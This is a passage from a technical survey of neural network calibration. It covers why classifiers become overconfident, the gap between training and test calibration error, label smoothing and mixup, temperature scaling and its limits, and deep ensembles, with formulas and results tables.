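- **Penalty chosen for the lowest test cross-entropy.** The model was better calibrated, but it went from overconfident to underconfident as it grew, and its test error was slightly higher.

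An analyst who can adjust only the penalty has to trade accuracy against calibration. Berta and colleagues likewise prove that a regularized classifier's calibration error and refinement error are lowest at different penalty strengths. But the trade-off disappears if the analyst can also rescale the logits after training. When Clarté and colleagues chose the penalty for accuracy and then fitted a temperature on held-out data, the excess fell to about 0.1 points and the peak disappeared.

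Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, explain why such a simple correction works. The expectation in the formula for $\Delta_p$ is the actual frequency at each fitted logit, so reporting it instead of $p$ gives a calibrated prediction. Computing it requires only the angle between the fitted and true weights, which can be estimated from the training data if the covariance of the features is known. No other function of the fitted logit comes closer to the true probabilities in squared error or Kullback–Leibler divergence. This correction is exactly a rescaling and a shift of the logit, known as Platt scaling, if the true activation is a probit curve, and very nearly that if it is a sigmoid. In the example with weights 1.77 times too long, dividing every logit by 2.65 brings confidences of up to 0.99 within about 0.3 points of the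 actual frequencies.

### How much this explains in deep networks

The theorem cannot apply directly to a network that classifies all its training images correctly, because no finite weights minimize its training loss. The closest comparison is with the last layer, which is a logistic regression on the features below it. If that layer had 64 features fixed in advance, two classes and 45,000 examples, the ratio $d/n$ would be 0.0014, and a predicted confidence of 0.9 would be too high by only about 0.2 percentage points. The 110-layer ResNet that Guo and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had an ECE of 4.6%.

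This calculation probably understates the effect of estimation error, because a network also learns its features from the same images. On CIFAR-100, the weights for each class are also estimated from far fewer images, which may partly explain why networks are more overconfident there than on CIFAR-10.

But the amount of data cannot explain the differences in calibration between networks trained on the same images. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues measured an ECE of 19.9% for a 19-layer VGG network on CIFAR-100 and 5.3% for a newer design, RepVGG-A2, in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023). The two networks' test errors were fairly close, at 26.4% and 22.5%. A fixed ratio of features to examples also cannot explain why the validation loss in Soudry and colleagues' long training run more than doubled while the error fell.

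Estimation error therefore probably contributes only a little to overconfidence in networks trained for many passes over their data, where the growth of the logits contributes far more. It could account for a larger share in models whose training stops well before they fit their training labels. No experiment has yet measured the two contributions separately in a deep network.

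## Calibration on training data and the gap to test data

Growing logits and estimation error can both make a model overconfident on new inputs while its confidence still matches its accuracy on the training examples. Carrell, Mallinar, Lucas and Nakkiran (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, therefore split the test ECE in the way learning theory splits test error:

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{test}} \;\le\; \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{train}} + \bigl|\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{test}} - \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{train}}\bigr|$$

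This inequality holds for any two numbers, so it is informative only in combination with two empirical claims about networks trained with cross-entropy:

- **Training claim.** The ECE on the training data is close to zero throughout training, even while the network still misclassifies many training examples.
- **Gap claim.** The difference between test and training ECE is no larger than the generalization gap, the difference between test and training error.

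If both claims are true, a network with 3% training error and 5% test error should have a test ECE of at most about 2%. Carrell and colleagues state them informally, as applying to most supervised learning, and say neither holds universally.

### Reused images against fresh ones

Their data came from CIFAR-5m, a set of about six million synthetic images. A generative model trained on CIFAR-10 produced the images, and a large classifier labelled them. The main experiments used only the images of cars and trucks. Some networks trained for 100 epochs on the same 10,000 images, while others received new images in every epoch, a million in total. Both groups processed the same number of images, without data augmentation, but only the networks trained on repeated images could memorize them.

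One network trained on reused images was a small vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate. Before about batch 1,000, its ECE was below 5% on both training and test images, although its test error was above 20%. It was well calibrated at batch 608, but by batch 992 most of its confidences were 0.9 or higher and its test ECE was rising, even though its test error was still falling. By batch 4,032, its training error and training ECE were near zero, and its test ECE was close to its test error.

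The same architecture kept a low test ECE when trained on fresh images. The network was the same size in both runs, so reusing images caused the higher test ECE in the other run.

Carrell and colleagues tested the gap claim by training six types of architecture on reused images: ResNets, DenseNets, plain deep convolutional networks, AlexNet (a convolutional network from 2012), vision transformers, and MLP-Mixers, which use neither convolutions nor attention. The claim held for all six throughout training, and in a version of the experiment with ten classes and 25,000 images.

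### Why test ECE approaches test error

A short calculation explains where the vision transformer ended up. Let $e$ be the test error and $u$ the average of one minus the confidence over the test set. In bin $m$, which holds a share $w_m$ of the predictions, call the same two quantities $e_m$ and $u_m$. The gap between accuracy and confidence in that bin is $|e_m - u_m|$, which differs from $e_m$ by at most $u_m$. Summing over bins gives

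$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{test}} = \sum_m w_m\,|e_m - u_m|, \qquad \bigl|\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{test}} - e\bigr| \le u.$$

With a test error of 20% and an average confidence of 97%, the test ECE must be between 17% and 23%. If the network fits its whole training set and training continues indefinitely without regularization, its logits keep growing. Confidence then approaches 100% on practically every input, so $u$ goes to zero and the test ECE approaches the test error.

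On the training set, $e$ is zero at that stage, so the training ECE equals the average of one minus the confidence, as Morosini and colleagues prove. This average also goes to zero. In the limit, the training claim is therefore true, and the gap claim holds with equality because both differences equal the test error.

Carrell and colleagues trained eight networks on between 500 and 10,000 images and found that final test ECE rose linearly with final test error. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because networks that have memorized their training images would show the same pattern anyway. The measurements from earlier in training, when the training error was still above zero, are a better test.

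There is a simple reason why the gap claim should hold at that stage too. Suppose a network is overconfident in every bin, on both training and test data. Its ECE is then its average confidence $c$ minus its accuracy, so

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{test}} - \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{train}} = (e_{\text{test}} - e_{\text{train}}) - (c_{\text{train}} - c_{\text{test}}).$$

If the test ECE is larger than the training ECE, the gap claim is true whenever the network is at least as confident on training images as on test images. One would expect this condition to hold, because training raises confidence on the training images directly and on other images only as a side effect. The equation also shows that the bound can be loose, since a network that becomes much less confident on unfamiliar images can have a large generalization gap and still be well calibrated.

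### Depth, width, augmentation and data size

If the generalization gap limits the test ECE, many of the factors that researchers have linked to calibration may affect it by changing the gap. Deeper and wider networks fit their training data more closely, which widens the gap unless test error falls equally fast. Augmentation, regularization and additional data narrow the gap by making memorization harder.

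This could explain why LeNet was better calibrated than the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 although it made more errors. LeNet has only five layers and probably misclassified many of its training images too, so its generalization gap would have been small. The gap would also explain why width had little effect on calibration in some of the large study's experiments and a clear effect in others, since the same increase in width may change the gap by different amounts on different data sets. Błasiok and colleagues apply the same idea to newer models, whose huge training sets should keep the gap small.

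These reinterpret old results and add no new measurements. Carrell and colleagues suspect that similar mechanisms produce the gaps in calibration and error. If so, the gap in error would accompany overconfidence without causing it.

### Later tests of the two claims

Morosini and colleagues found that in their small two-hidden-layer networks, the training ECE started low, rose in the middle of training and then fell again. It rose and fell with the sharpness of the loss, which is its curvature in the most curved direction. They explain this link by the margins. When all training examples are correctly classified, the average of $e^{-m}$ over the training margins $m$ bounds the ECE from both sides and also limits the sharpness, provided the logits don't respond too strongly to changes in the weights.

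They also trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with several optimizers, including AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and SAM (sharpness-aware minimization), which searches for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly.

| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Training ECE | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 100% | 75.2% | 0.0% | 8.1% |
| AdamW | 100% | 80.7% | 0.0% | 6.1% |
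| Muon | 99.5% | 80.3% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| SAM | 100% | 85.0% | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| Muon with CalMO | 99.9% | 81.7% | 0.8% | 1.9% |

Both claims hold in every row, but the bound is loose. With SGD, the generalization gap is 24.8 percentage points and the ECE gap is 8.1. With SAM, they are 15.0 and 1.4. The test figures come from the step with the best validation performance, before further training harmed the models, so the final test ECEs were probably higher.

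CalMO, a training objective proposed by Morosini and colleagues, adds two penalties to the cross-entropy. One applies when a small change to an image, chosen to mislead the network, alters the prediction, and the other when the margin is very sensitive to the input. With the Muon optimizer, CalMO cut the test ECE from 6.5% to 1.9%, while the generalization gap only shrank from 19.2 to 18.2 points. Good calibration therefore doesn't require a small generalization gap.

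*A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives a clear counterexample to the training claim. Differential privacy limits how much any single training example can influence the trained model. The usual method, DP-SGD, shortens ("clips") any example's gradient that exceeds a maximum length and adds noise to every update. The researchers used DP-SGD to fine-tune RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Training and test ECE were both high and close together. Test ECE was 14.9%, compared with 2.8% after ordinary training, and accuracy was 85.0% instead of 91.4%.

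The difference remained when they stopped ordinary training early to match the private models' accuracy, so lower accuracy did not explain it. On a related task, adding noise without clipping gave a low ECE, so they attribute the difference to clipping. To see how clipping can cause overconfidence, suppose a two-class network gives its predicted class the same logit advantage $z$ on every example and is right 85% of the time. Each correct example pushes $z$ up with strength $1 - \sigma(z)$, and each error pushes it down with strength $\sigma(z)$. These pushes balance at a confidence of 85%. If clipping limits every push to 0.1, the pushes from errors lose most of their strength, and the balance moves to a confidence of 98.2%. The clipped updates no longer minimize cross-entropy, so the guarantee of calibration that comes with minimizing it doesn't apply.

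*What You See is What You Get* (Kulynych, Yang and colleagues, 2022) proves that privacy limits the gap. For any quantity between 0 and 1 that can be computed for a single example, the expected averages on training and new data differ by at most $(e^{\varepsilon}-1)/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy, and a related result covers calibration. The limit is 0.05 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ but 0.999 for $\varepsilon = 8$, the value in the RoBERTa experiment, so this general bound does not explain the small gap observed there.

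### What has been proved

Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, bound the gap between training and test binned ECE in two-class problems. They imagine drawing examples in pairs and tossing a coin to decide which of each pair goes into the training set. The less information a network's predictions contain about the coin tosses, the smaller the bound. The bound was small enough to be useful for trained deep networks, but it doesn't show when the training ECE is small.

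Futami and Nitanda bound both the smooth calibration error on the training set and its gap to test data. On the training set, this error is at most the average absolute difference between label and predicted probability, so an algorithm that drives these differences to zero produces a predictor that is calibrated there. They apply this analysis to kernel boosting, which builds a predictor step by step from functions that measure similarity to the training examples. After $T$ steps of size $w$ on $n$ examples, the training part of their bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt{wT}$, while the part for the gap grows like $\sqrt{wT/n}$.

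Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound is smallest when $wT \approx \sqrt{n}$, where both parts are of order $n^{-1/4}$. Halving the guaranteed error then takes 16 times as much data. A similar trade-off appears in their bounds for wide two-layer networks. The results assume two classes and training data that the model can separate with a margin. Because they are upper bounds, they are consistent with calibration getting worse during long training but don't prove that it does. Wu and colleagues prove this for logistic regression with at least as many features as examples.

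### Soft labels and underconfidence

The training claim also fails when the training labels are deliberately soft. Label smoothing with ten classes and a mixing weight of 0.1 sets a target of 0.91 for the labelled class. A network that fits these targets classifies every training example correctly with 91% confidence, so its training ECE is 9%. If it is also 91% confident on test images and classifies 97% of them correctly, its generalization gap is 3 points and its test ECE is 6%. The gap claim still holds, since the two ECEs differ by 3 points. But a small generalization gap no longer implies good calibration. In this example, a larger gap would lower the test ECE, which would reach zero at a test accuracy of 91%.

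Mixup has a similar effect. It trains a network on weighted averages of two images, with labels averaged in the same proportions. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) argues that these averaged labels lower a network's confidence on training images even when its predictions are correct.

Whether that helps depends on how overconfident the network would otherwise have been. *On Mixup Training* (2019) found that mixup and label smoothing generally reduced overconfidence and improved calibration. In *Co-Mixup* (2021), however, ordinary mixup raised the ECE on CIFAR-100 from 3.9% to 17.7%, and the networks trained with mixup tended to be underconfident. On ImageNet, mixup lowered the ECE from 5.9% to 1.2%. In Morosini and colleagues' experiments, adding label smoothing to SAM raised test accuracy from 85.0% to 86.2% but also raised the ECE from 2.0% to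 6.7%.

A different loss can produce even stronger underconfidence. If a ten-class network trained with squared error outputs a raw score of 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, softmax converts those scores to a confidence of only 23%. With a perfect fit, the training ECE would be 77%.

Post-hoc recalibration by dividing all logits by the same positive number can sharply reduce test ECE without changing training error, test error or the generalization gap between them. But if a network classifies all its training images correctly, lowering its confidence to suit the test images makes it underconfident on the training images.

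## Temperature scaling: correcting confidence with one parameter

Temperature scaling divides all of a trained network's logits by one positive number $T$, the temperature. Guo and colleagues introduced it as a recalibration method in 2017, simplifying Platt scaling. According to *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of recalibration methods, it is still the most widely used one for problems with more than two classes.

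### The procedure

1. **Hold out data.** Set aside labelled examples from the same distribution as the data the network will meet. The validation set used for tuning the training settings will do.
2. **Train the network and freeze it.** No weight changes after this step.
3. **Fit $T$.** Compute the logits $z_i$ of each of the $n$ held-out examples, and choose the $T > 0$ that minimizes their average NLL:

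$$T^* = \arg\min_{T>0}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{e^{z_{i,y_i}/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_{i,k}/T}}$$

4. **Divide.** For every new input, divide the logits by $T^*$ before applying the softmax.

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, which approaches $1/K$ as $T$ grows, and a temperature below 1 raises it. Dividing the logits by a positive number keeps them in the same order, so the predicted classes and the accuracy don't change.

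The training examples can't replace the held-out ones, because fitting $T$ to examples that the network classifies perfectly would push it towards zero.

The two-class network from the simplified example has a margin of 6 on every input, which gives a confidence of 99.75%, but its test accuracy is 95%. The held-out NLL is lowest when confidence equals accuracy, so $\sigma(6/T) = 0.95$, which gives $6/T = \ln 19 = 2.94$ and $T \approx 2.04$. The ECE falls from 4.75% to zero and the test NLL from 0.30 to 0.20, while the same 5% of inputs remain misclassified.

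In general, setting the derivative of the loss with respect to $1/T$ to zero gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_{i,y_i} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_k p_{i,k}\, z_{i,k},$$

where the $p_{i,k}$ are the rescaled probabilities. The average logit of the true class must equal the average logit under the network's own probabilities. Guo and colleagues show that, among all probabilities that meet this condition, temperature scaling gives those with the highest entropy. It is a single condition on an average over the whole held-out set, which is why the method needs little data and also why it can miss errors that cancel in the average.

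The fit takes a fraction of a second. The loss is convex in $1/T$, so its derivative crosses zero at most once, and Berta and colleagues find the crossing by repeatedly halving an interval. If the network classifies every held-out example correctly, there is no crossing and $T$ goes to zero. As a safeguard, they mix the scaled probabilities with a uniform distribution, giving the uniform distribution a weight of $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of held-out examples.

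### The 2017 comparison

Guo and colleagues compared temperature scaling with more flexible methods, all fitted on the same held-out data:

- **Histogram binning** sorts the predicted probabilities into bins and replaces each one with the observed frequency in its bin.
- **Isotonic regression** fits a non-decreasing step function and chooses the positions of the steps as well as their heights.
- **Vector scaling** multiplies each class's logit by its own number and adds another.
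- **Matrix scaling** replaces the logits $z$ with $Wz + b$, where $W$ is a full $K \times K$ matrix.

For the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, with 5,000 held-out images, the results were:

| Method | ECE | Test error | Test NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.53% | 27.83% | 1.50 |
| Temperature scaling | 1.26% | 27.83% | 1.04 |
| Vector scaling | 1.32% | 27.82% | 1.05 |
| Histogram binning | 2.66% | 34.78% | 1.44 |
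| Isotonic regression | 4.99% | 28.41% | 1.21 |
| Matrix scaling | 25.49% | 38.77% | 2.56 |

Temperature scaling removed more than 90% of the expected calibration error (ECE) with a single parameter. Matrix scaling had to fit 10,100 parameters on 5,000 images and overfitted so badly that it increased the ECE. On CIFAR-10, where matrix scaling has only 110 parameters, it reached an ECE of 1.0% and a slightly lower negative log-likelihood (NLL) than temperature scaling.

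The two binning methods adjust each class's probability separately, so the class with the highest probability can change. On ImageNet, histogram binning raised the test error of a 152-layer ResNet from 22% to 48%.

Guo and colleagues' results include a few exceptions to their claim that temperature scaling beat every other method on the image tasks. For the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, for example, the ECE was 0.83% after temperature scaling and 0.58% after histogram binning. On the Reuters articles, where the network was already well calibrated, temperature scaling raised the ECE from 0.85% to 0.91%.

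Vector scaling can fit a different factor for each class, but the fitted factors were nearly all the same. Guo and colleagues concluded that miscalibration in these networks is "intrinsically low dimensional", meaning that most of it lay in the overall scale of the logits.

The success of temperature scaling is what we would expect if training mainly inflates the logits. The fitted temperature of a CIFAR-100 network also rose throughout training, as its predictions became more extreme. But the success of the method alone doesn't establish the cause of the overconfidence, because dividing the logits by one number also almost completely corrects the overconfidence that estimation error causes in logistic regression.

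### When one number is enough

Berta and colleagues describe a case in which temperature scaling removes all the calibration error. Suppose two classes are equally common, and a classifier's logit $t$ is normally distributed with mean $m$ in one class, mean $-m$ in the other and variance $s^2$ in both. By Bayes' rule, the true log-odds of the first class given $t$ are

$$\frac{(t+m)^2 - (t-m)^2}{2s^2} = \frac{2m}{s^2}\,t.$$

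The correct logit is a fixed multiple of the reported one, so a single temperature, $T = s^2/(2m)$, calibrates every prediction. If $m = 4$ and $s = 4$, then $T = 2$, and a reported confidence of 98% should be 88%. If one class is more common, the correction also needs an added constant, as in Platt scaling. With more than two classes, the analogous correction requires matrix scaling.

### Choosing when to stop training

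If recalibration can remove most calibration error after training, there is little reason to consider that error when deciding when to stop training. Berta and colleagues base a training procedure on this idea. They split the validation loss of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 into calibration error and refinement error, and found that the two reached their minima at different epochs. The epoch with the lowest total loss was optimal for neither.

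Some invented numbers show the cost:

| | Epoch 40 | Epoch 80 | Epoch 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Refinement error | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Validation loss | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

The usual rule selects epoch 80, where perfect recalibration lowers the loss to 0.20. Epoch 120 has a higher loss before recalibration, but perfect recalibration would lower it to 0.17. Temperature scaling leaves refinement error unchanged because it never merges two different predictions into one.

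The procedure fits a temperature on the validation set after every epoch, records the validation loss after scaling, and selects the epoch where this loss is lowest. The scaled loss estimates refinement error. Fitting and evaluating $T$ on the same validation examples worked as well as cross-validation, probably because there is only one parameter to overfit.

Berta and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet and a Wide ResNet ten times on each of three data sets and applied temperature scaling to every final model. These are the average test losses under the two stopping rules:

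| Data set | Network | Lowest validation loss | Lowest validation loss after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 1.015 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | 0.798 | 0.771 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.161 | 0.154 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 0.123 | 0.120 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 0.120 | 0.119 |
| SVHN | Wide ResNet | 0.109 | 0.109 |

The gain on CIFAR-100 is about 3%, well outside the variation between runs, and accuracy barely drops. There is practically no gain on SVHN. Stopping training at the highest validation accuracy gave part of the gain on CIFAR-100 and most of it on CIFAR-10, but it often led to a poor loss on tabular data.

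The tabular tests covered 196 data sets and included both boosted trees and neural networks. The new rule helped on most of the larger data sets, but on those with fewer than about 10,000 examples (1,600 for validation), the results were too noisy to show a clear benefit.

Refinement error can reach its minimum before or after calibration error. Berta and colleagues analyze logistic regression with a weight penalty, relaxing the penalty step by step, which has much the same effect as training longer. Calibration error reaches its minimum first if most features are about equally informative, as they also see in image networks, but refinement error does if a few informative features are hidden among many poor ones. In some of these cases, choosing the penalty by refinement error and then recalibrating lowers the loss by up to 25%.

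### Preventing overconfidence can leave less to correct

A network with a low ECE after training may not have the lowest ECE after recalibration. Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, trained 32-layer ResNets with ordinary cross-entropy and with three methods that discourage high confidence: label smoothing, a penalty on the absolute size of the logits, and focal loss. Focal loss multiplies each example's cross-entropy by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability of the true class, so examples the network already fits well contribute less to the loss.

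| Training method | CIFAR-10: ECE before | CIFAR-10: ECE after | CIFAR-10: fitted $T$ | CIFAR-100: ECE before | CIFAR-100: ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 6.43% | 0.95% | 2.51 | 19.53% | 1.35% |
| Label smoothing | 2.72% | 2.54% | 0.96 | 2.27% | 1.37% |
| Logit penalty | 2.93% | 2.71% | 0.95 | 8.07% | 3.92% |
| Focal loss | 3.00% | 1.39% | 0.76 | 2.34% | 2.14% |

All three methods were much better calibrated than cross-entropy before temperature scaling, but cross-entropy was the best calibrated afterwards. Its advantage over label smoothing on CIFAR-100 was negligible. On a collection of newsgroup posts, however, the logit penalty had a lower ECE than cross-entropy even after scaling, at 2.71% against 3.11%.

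Wang and colleagues chose each method's strength by its test ECE before scaling, so a different strength might have done better after scaling. This probably doesn't explain the result for label smoothing, because in a separate comparison stronger smoothing generally led to a higher ECE even with the best possible temperature.

Their explanation is that these methods erase differences between easy and hard examples. They measured each training image's difficulty by the epoch from which the network always classified it correctly. With cross-entropy, the largest logits covered a wide range and still separated images learned early from those learned late. Label smoothing and the logit penalty compressed the logits into a narrow range where the two groups overlapped. The average confidence was then about right, but a single temperature can't restore the lost differences.

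To test the opposite approach, Wang and colleagues replaced the factor in focal loss with $(1+p)^\gamma$, which gives more weight to examples the network already fits. This "inverse focal loss" generally made networks more overconfident. But after temperature scaling, they were better calibrated on both CIFAR data sets than networks trained with cross-entropy. No loss was best on every data set. Cross-entropy already did well on SVHN, and a mild version of ordinary focal loss was best on the newsgroup posts.

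Minderer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for networks trained on ImageNet. They recommended training without label smoothing and recalibrating afterwards, even though the networks trained with label smoothing had the lowest ECE before temperature scaling. Comparing training methods by their ECE before recalibration can therefore favour the wrong one if recalibration is possible.

### Errors that differ between inputs

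If a network is overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others, one temperature may correct neither. The logistic regression with two overlapping classes is an extreme case. Dividing its logits by $T$ only changes the slope, and the fitted slope already minimizes the cross-entropy, so the best temperature is exactly 1 and all the calibration error remains. Histogram binning with suitable bins would remove it.

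The ECE can also miss calibration errors that differ by class. Suppose a two-class network predicts "cat" and "fox" equally often, always with 90% confidence, and is right on 98% of its cat predictions and 82% of its fox predictions. Its ECE is zero and its best temperature is 1. Fitting the temperature separately would give 0.56 for cat predictions and 1.45 for fox predictions.

Several methods let the temperature vary between inputs. Ji, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *Bin-wise Temperature Scaling (BTS)*, fit a separate temperature for each bin, using altered copies of the validation images as extra data, and report better calibration on several data sets and networks. *It Is Likely That Your Loss Should be a Likelihood* predicts a temperature for each input from its logits or features, which tended to work better than a single temperature or vector scaling. According to *The Hitchhiker's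 Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), extra temperatures require more validation data and increase the risk of overfitting.

The poor result for matrix scaling in 2017 also depended on how it was fitted. Guo and colleagues expected any method with tens of thousands of parameters to overfit a small validation set, even with regularization. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, penalize the diagonal entries, the off-diagonal entries and the added constants separately, and report substantial gains over existing methods based on logistic regression. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) describes carefully regularized matrix scaling as competitive with temperature scaling. A single scale therefore accounts for most of the error in the 2017 networks, but the remaining error can be worth correcting if there is enough data.

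Fitting even one parameter requires adequate data. Mozafari (2018), in *Attended Temperature Scaling*, found that temperature scaling works poorly when the validation set is small or contains wrong labels. Wang and colleagues, however, found that small validation sets were enough for a low ECE, in tests that went down to 1,000 images or 200 newsgroup posts.

### How much error remains

The ECE of 1.26% after temperature scaling may understate the remaining miscalibration, because overconfidence and underconfidence can still cancel within a bin. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) found in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that temperature scaling and Platt scaling are less well calibrated than reported, and that the usual estimates can't determine by how much. The fall from 16.53% is far too large to be a product of binning, so only the amount of miscalibration that remains is in doubt.

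Histogram binning avoids this problem because it outputs only a few distinct values, so one can check the accuracy at each directly. But it needs on the order of $B/\epsilon^2$ examples to reach an error of $\epsilon$ with $B$ distinct outputs, compared with $1/\epsilon^2$ for scaling methods. Kumar, Liang and Ma combine the two by fitting a scaling function first and then binning its outputs. Their method has a guarantee on the true error, and its calibration error on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet was 35% lower than that of histogram binning.

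### Overlapping classes

When classes overlap, the top-class probability may be correct after temperature scaling while the other class probabilities are badly wrong. Chidambaram and Ge (2023) prove in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* that even the ideal temperature, chosen with knowledge of the true probabilities, can fail for networks that fit all their training labels with high confidence.

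Suppose there are 1,000 classes and two of them are equally likely for a given kind of image. The network predicts one of them because a nearby training image had that label, and gives all the other classes equal logits. The best temperature correctly lowers its confidence in that class to 50%, but spreads the other 50% over 999 classes instead of the one plausible alternative. The cross-entropy is 4.15, compared with 0.69 for the true probabilities, and this gap grows with the logarithm of the number of classes. A real network may do better if it gives the plausible alternative a clearly higher logit than the rest, a case the theorem's assumptions exclude.

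Their experiments are weaker evidence. They compared temperature scaling with mixup on data with added label noise, and mixup had a much lower test loss. But as $T$ grows, any network's loss approaches $\ln K$, the loss of a uniform guess, so a well-fitted temperature should not leave the loss far above $\ln K$. In 8 of their 12 settings, the loss after scaling was higher than $\ln K$. With two heavily overlapping classes, for example, it was 3.73, while $\ln 2$ is 0.69. The fitting procedure evidently stopped short of the best temperature, so these results don't show how well temperature scaling can work.

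### Labels on which people disagree

Validation labels usually record one answer per example, often a majority vote. If 60% of people see a cat in a blurred photograph and 40% see a dog, the majority label is always "cat", and a temperature fitted to such labels will tend to leave the model overconfident. Single labels avoid this problem if each one is the answer of a randomly chosen person, because the expected cross-entropy is then the same as with the full distribution of answers.

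*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) compared networks' probabilities with the answers of many people. It used about 51 answers per CIFAR-10 test image and, for language, 100 judgments per example on whether one sentence follows from another. Dogah fitted one temperature to ordinary labels and another to half of the distributions of human answers, then compared the two temperatures on the other half using the Brier score.

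The temperature fitted to ordinary labels did worse than the one fitted to human answers in all nine comparisons. The difference in Brier score was only 0.002 to 0.003 for images but 0.045 to 0.134 for language, where fitting to human answers gave a temperature roughly two to three and a half times as high. Isotonic regression showed the same pattern, so the problem isn't specific to temperature scaling.

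The type of label is only one possible reason for the gap. Dogah fitted the first temperature by NLL and the second by Brier score. The language examples also came from a collection of unusually ambiguous sentences, whereas the ordinary labels came from a standard validation set. On one part of that collection, the smallest language model's ECE against the majority answers was still 24% after ordinary temperature scaling, but 4% with the other temperature. Both figures use majority labels, so those labels can't explain the difference. Much of the gap probably arose because the validation examples were easier than the test examples, and a fitted temperature is reliable only for data like those used to fit it.

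## Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several networks of the same design, each trained from different random initial weights. Unlike temperature scaling, which changes only a network's confidence and needs labelled data held out from training, an ensemble needs no extra data and usually improves accuracy as well.

### The recipe

Combining neural networks was already a common way to gain accuracy when Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed it as a way to get better probabilities. Their recipe has four steps:

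1. **Choose a proper loss**, such as cross-entropy or the Brier score.
2. **Train $M$ networks separately.** Each starts from its own random weights and sees the whole training set in its own random order. The default is five networks.
3. **Add adversarial examples (optional).** For each training input $x$, create $x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell)$, a slightly altered copy that raises the loss $\ell$, and train on both with the same label. The step $\epsilon$ is 1% of the input's range.
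4. **Average the probabilities:** $\bar p_k(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p^{(m)}_k(x)$.

Ensembles of decision trees often train each tree on a random resample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made neural networks perform worse, since each network then misses many of the training examples. Random initialization and random ordering of the data made the networks differ enough without resampling.

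On ImageNet they used Inception, a convolutional network, without adversarial training:

| Networks | Error | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 |
| 3 | 19.7% | 0.836 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 |

Going from one network to two gave more than half of the improvement in NLL that came from going from one to ten. On SVHN and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, ensembles also beat Monte Carlo dropout, which averages predictions from one network with different units randomly switched off. Adversarial training helped ensembles of every size on MNIST, but on SVHN it helped a single network slightly and larger ensembles hardly at all.

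Lakshminarayanan and colleagues took the lower NLL and Brier score as signs of good calibration. But both scores also contain refinement error, which falls when an ensemble separates the classes better, so these results don't show how much calibration improved.

### What averaging does to confidence and loss

Suppose three networks give class A probabilities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.35, and the only other class is B. The third network picks B with a confidence of 0.65, so the average confidence of the three is 0.86. The ensemble picks A with a confidence of only 0.76.

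Averaging can never raise the top probability above the members' average confidence:

$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p^{(m)}_k \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \max_k p^{(m)}_k$$

When an ensemble averages its members' predicted probabilities, its confidence cannot exceed their average confidence, because no member gives the ensemble's chosen class more than its own top probability. The two are equal if all members rank the same class first, so the entire reduction in confidence comes from inputs on which the members disagree about the class. At least one member is wrong on each of these inputs. The ensemble is usually also more accurate than its members, so ensembling reduces overconfidence by both lowering confidence and raising accuracy.

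The ensemble's log loss is also never worse than the average of its members' losses. Minus the logarithm is a convex function, so by Jensen's inequality

$$-\log\Bigl(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p^{(m)}_y\Bigr) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \bigl(-\log p^{(m)}_y\bigr).$$

If A is the true class in the example, the members' average loss is 0.37 and the ensemble's is 0.27. If B is the true class, the losses are 2.45 and 1.43. For the Brier score, the ensemble improves on the members' average score by exactly the variance of their probabilities, summed over classes. The guarantee compares the ensemble with its average member, so the best member may still have a lower loss than the ensemble. The guarantee also doesn't cover calibration, because calibration error can rise while the total loss falls, as long as refinement error falls by more.

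### When the members are already calibrated

If every member is calibrated for its top class, the members' average confidence equals their average accuracy. The ensemble's average confidence can't be higher than the members' average confidence. So if the ensemble is more accurate than its average member, it must be underconfident overall.

Averaging the predictions of calibrated networks can make an ensemble underconfident. In an idealized case, two networks choose between two equally common classes. Each always reports 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree on 68% of inputs, and 94% of those shared answers are correct, but the averaged confidence is still 80% because averaging does not count agreement as extra evidence. The effect is smaller for real networks trained on the same images because they share many mistakes.

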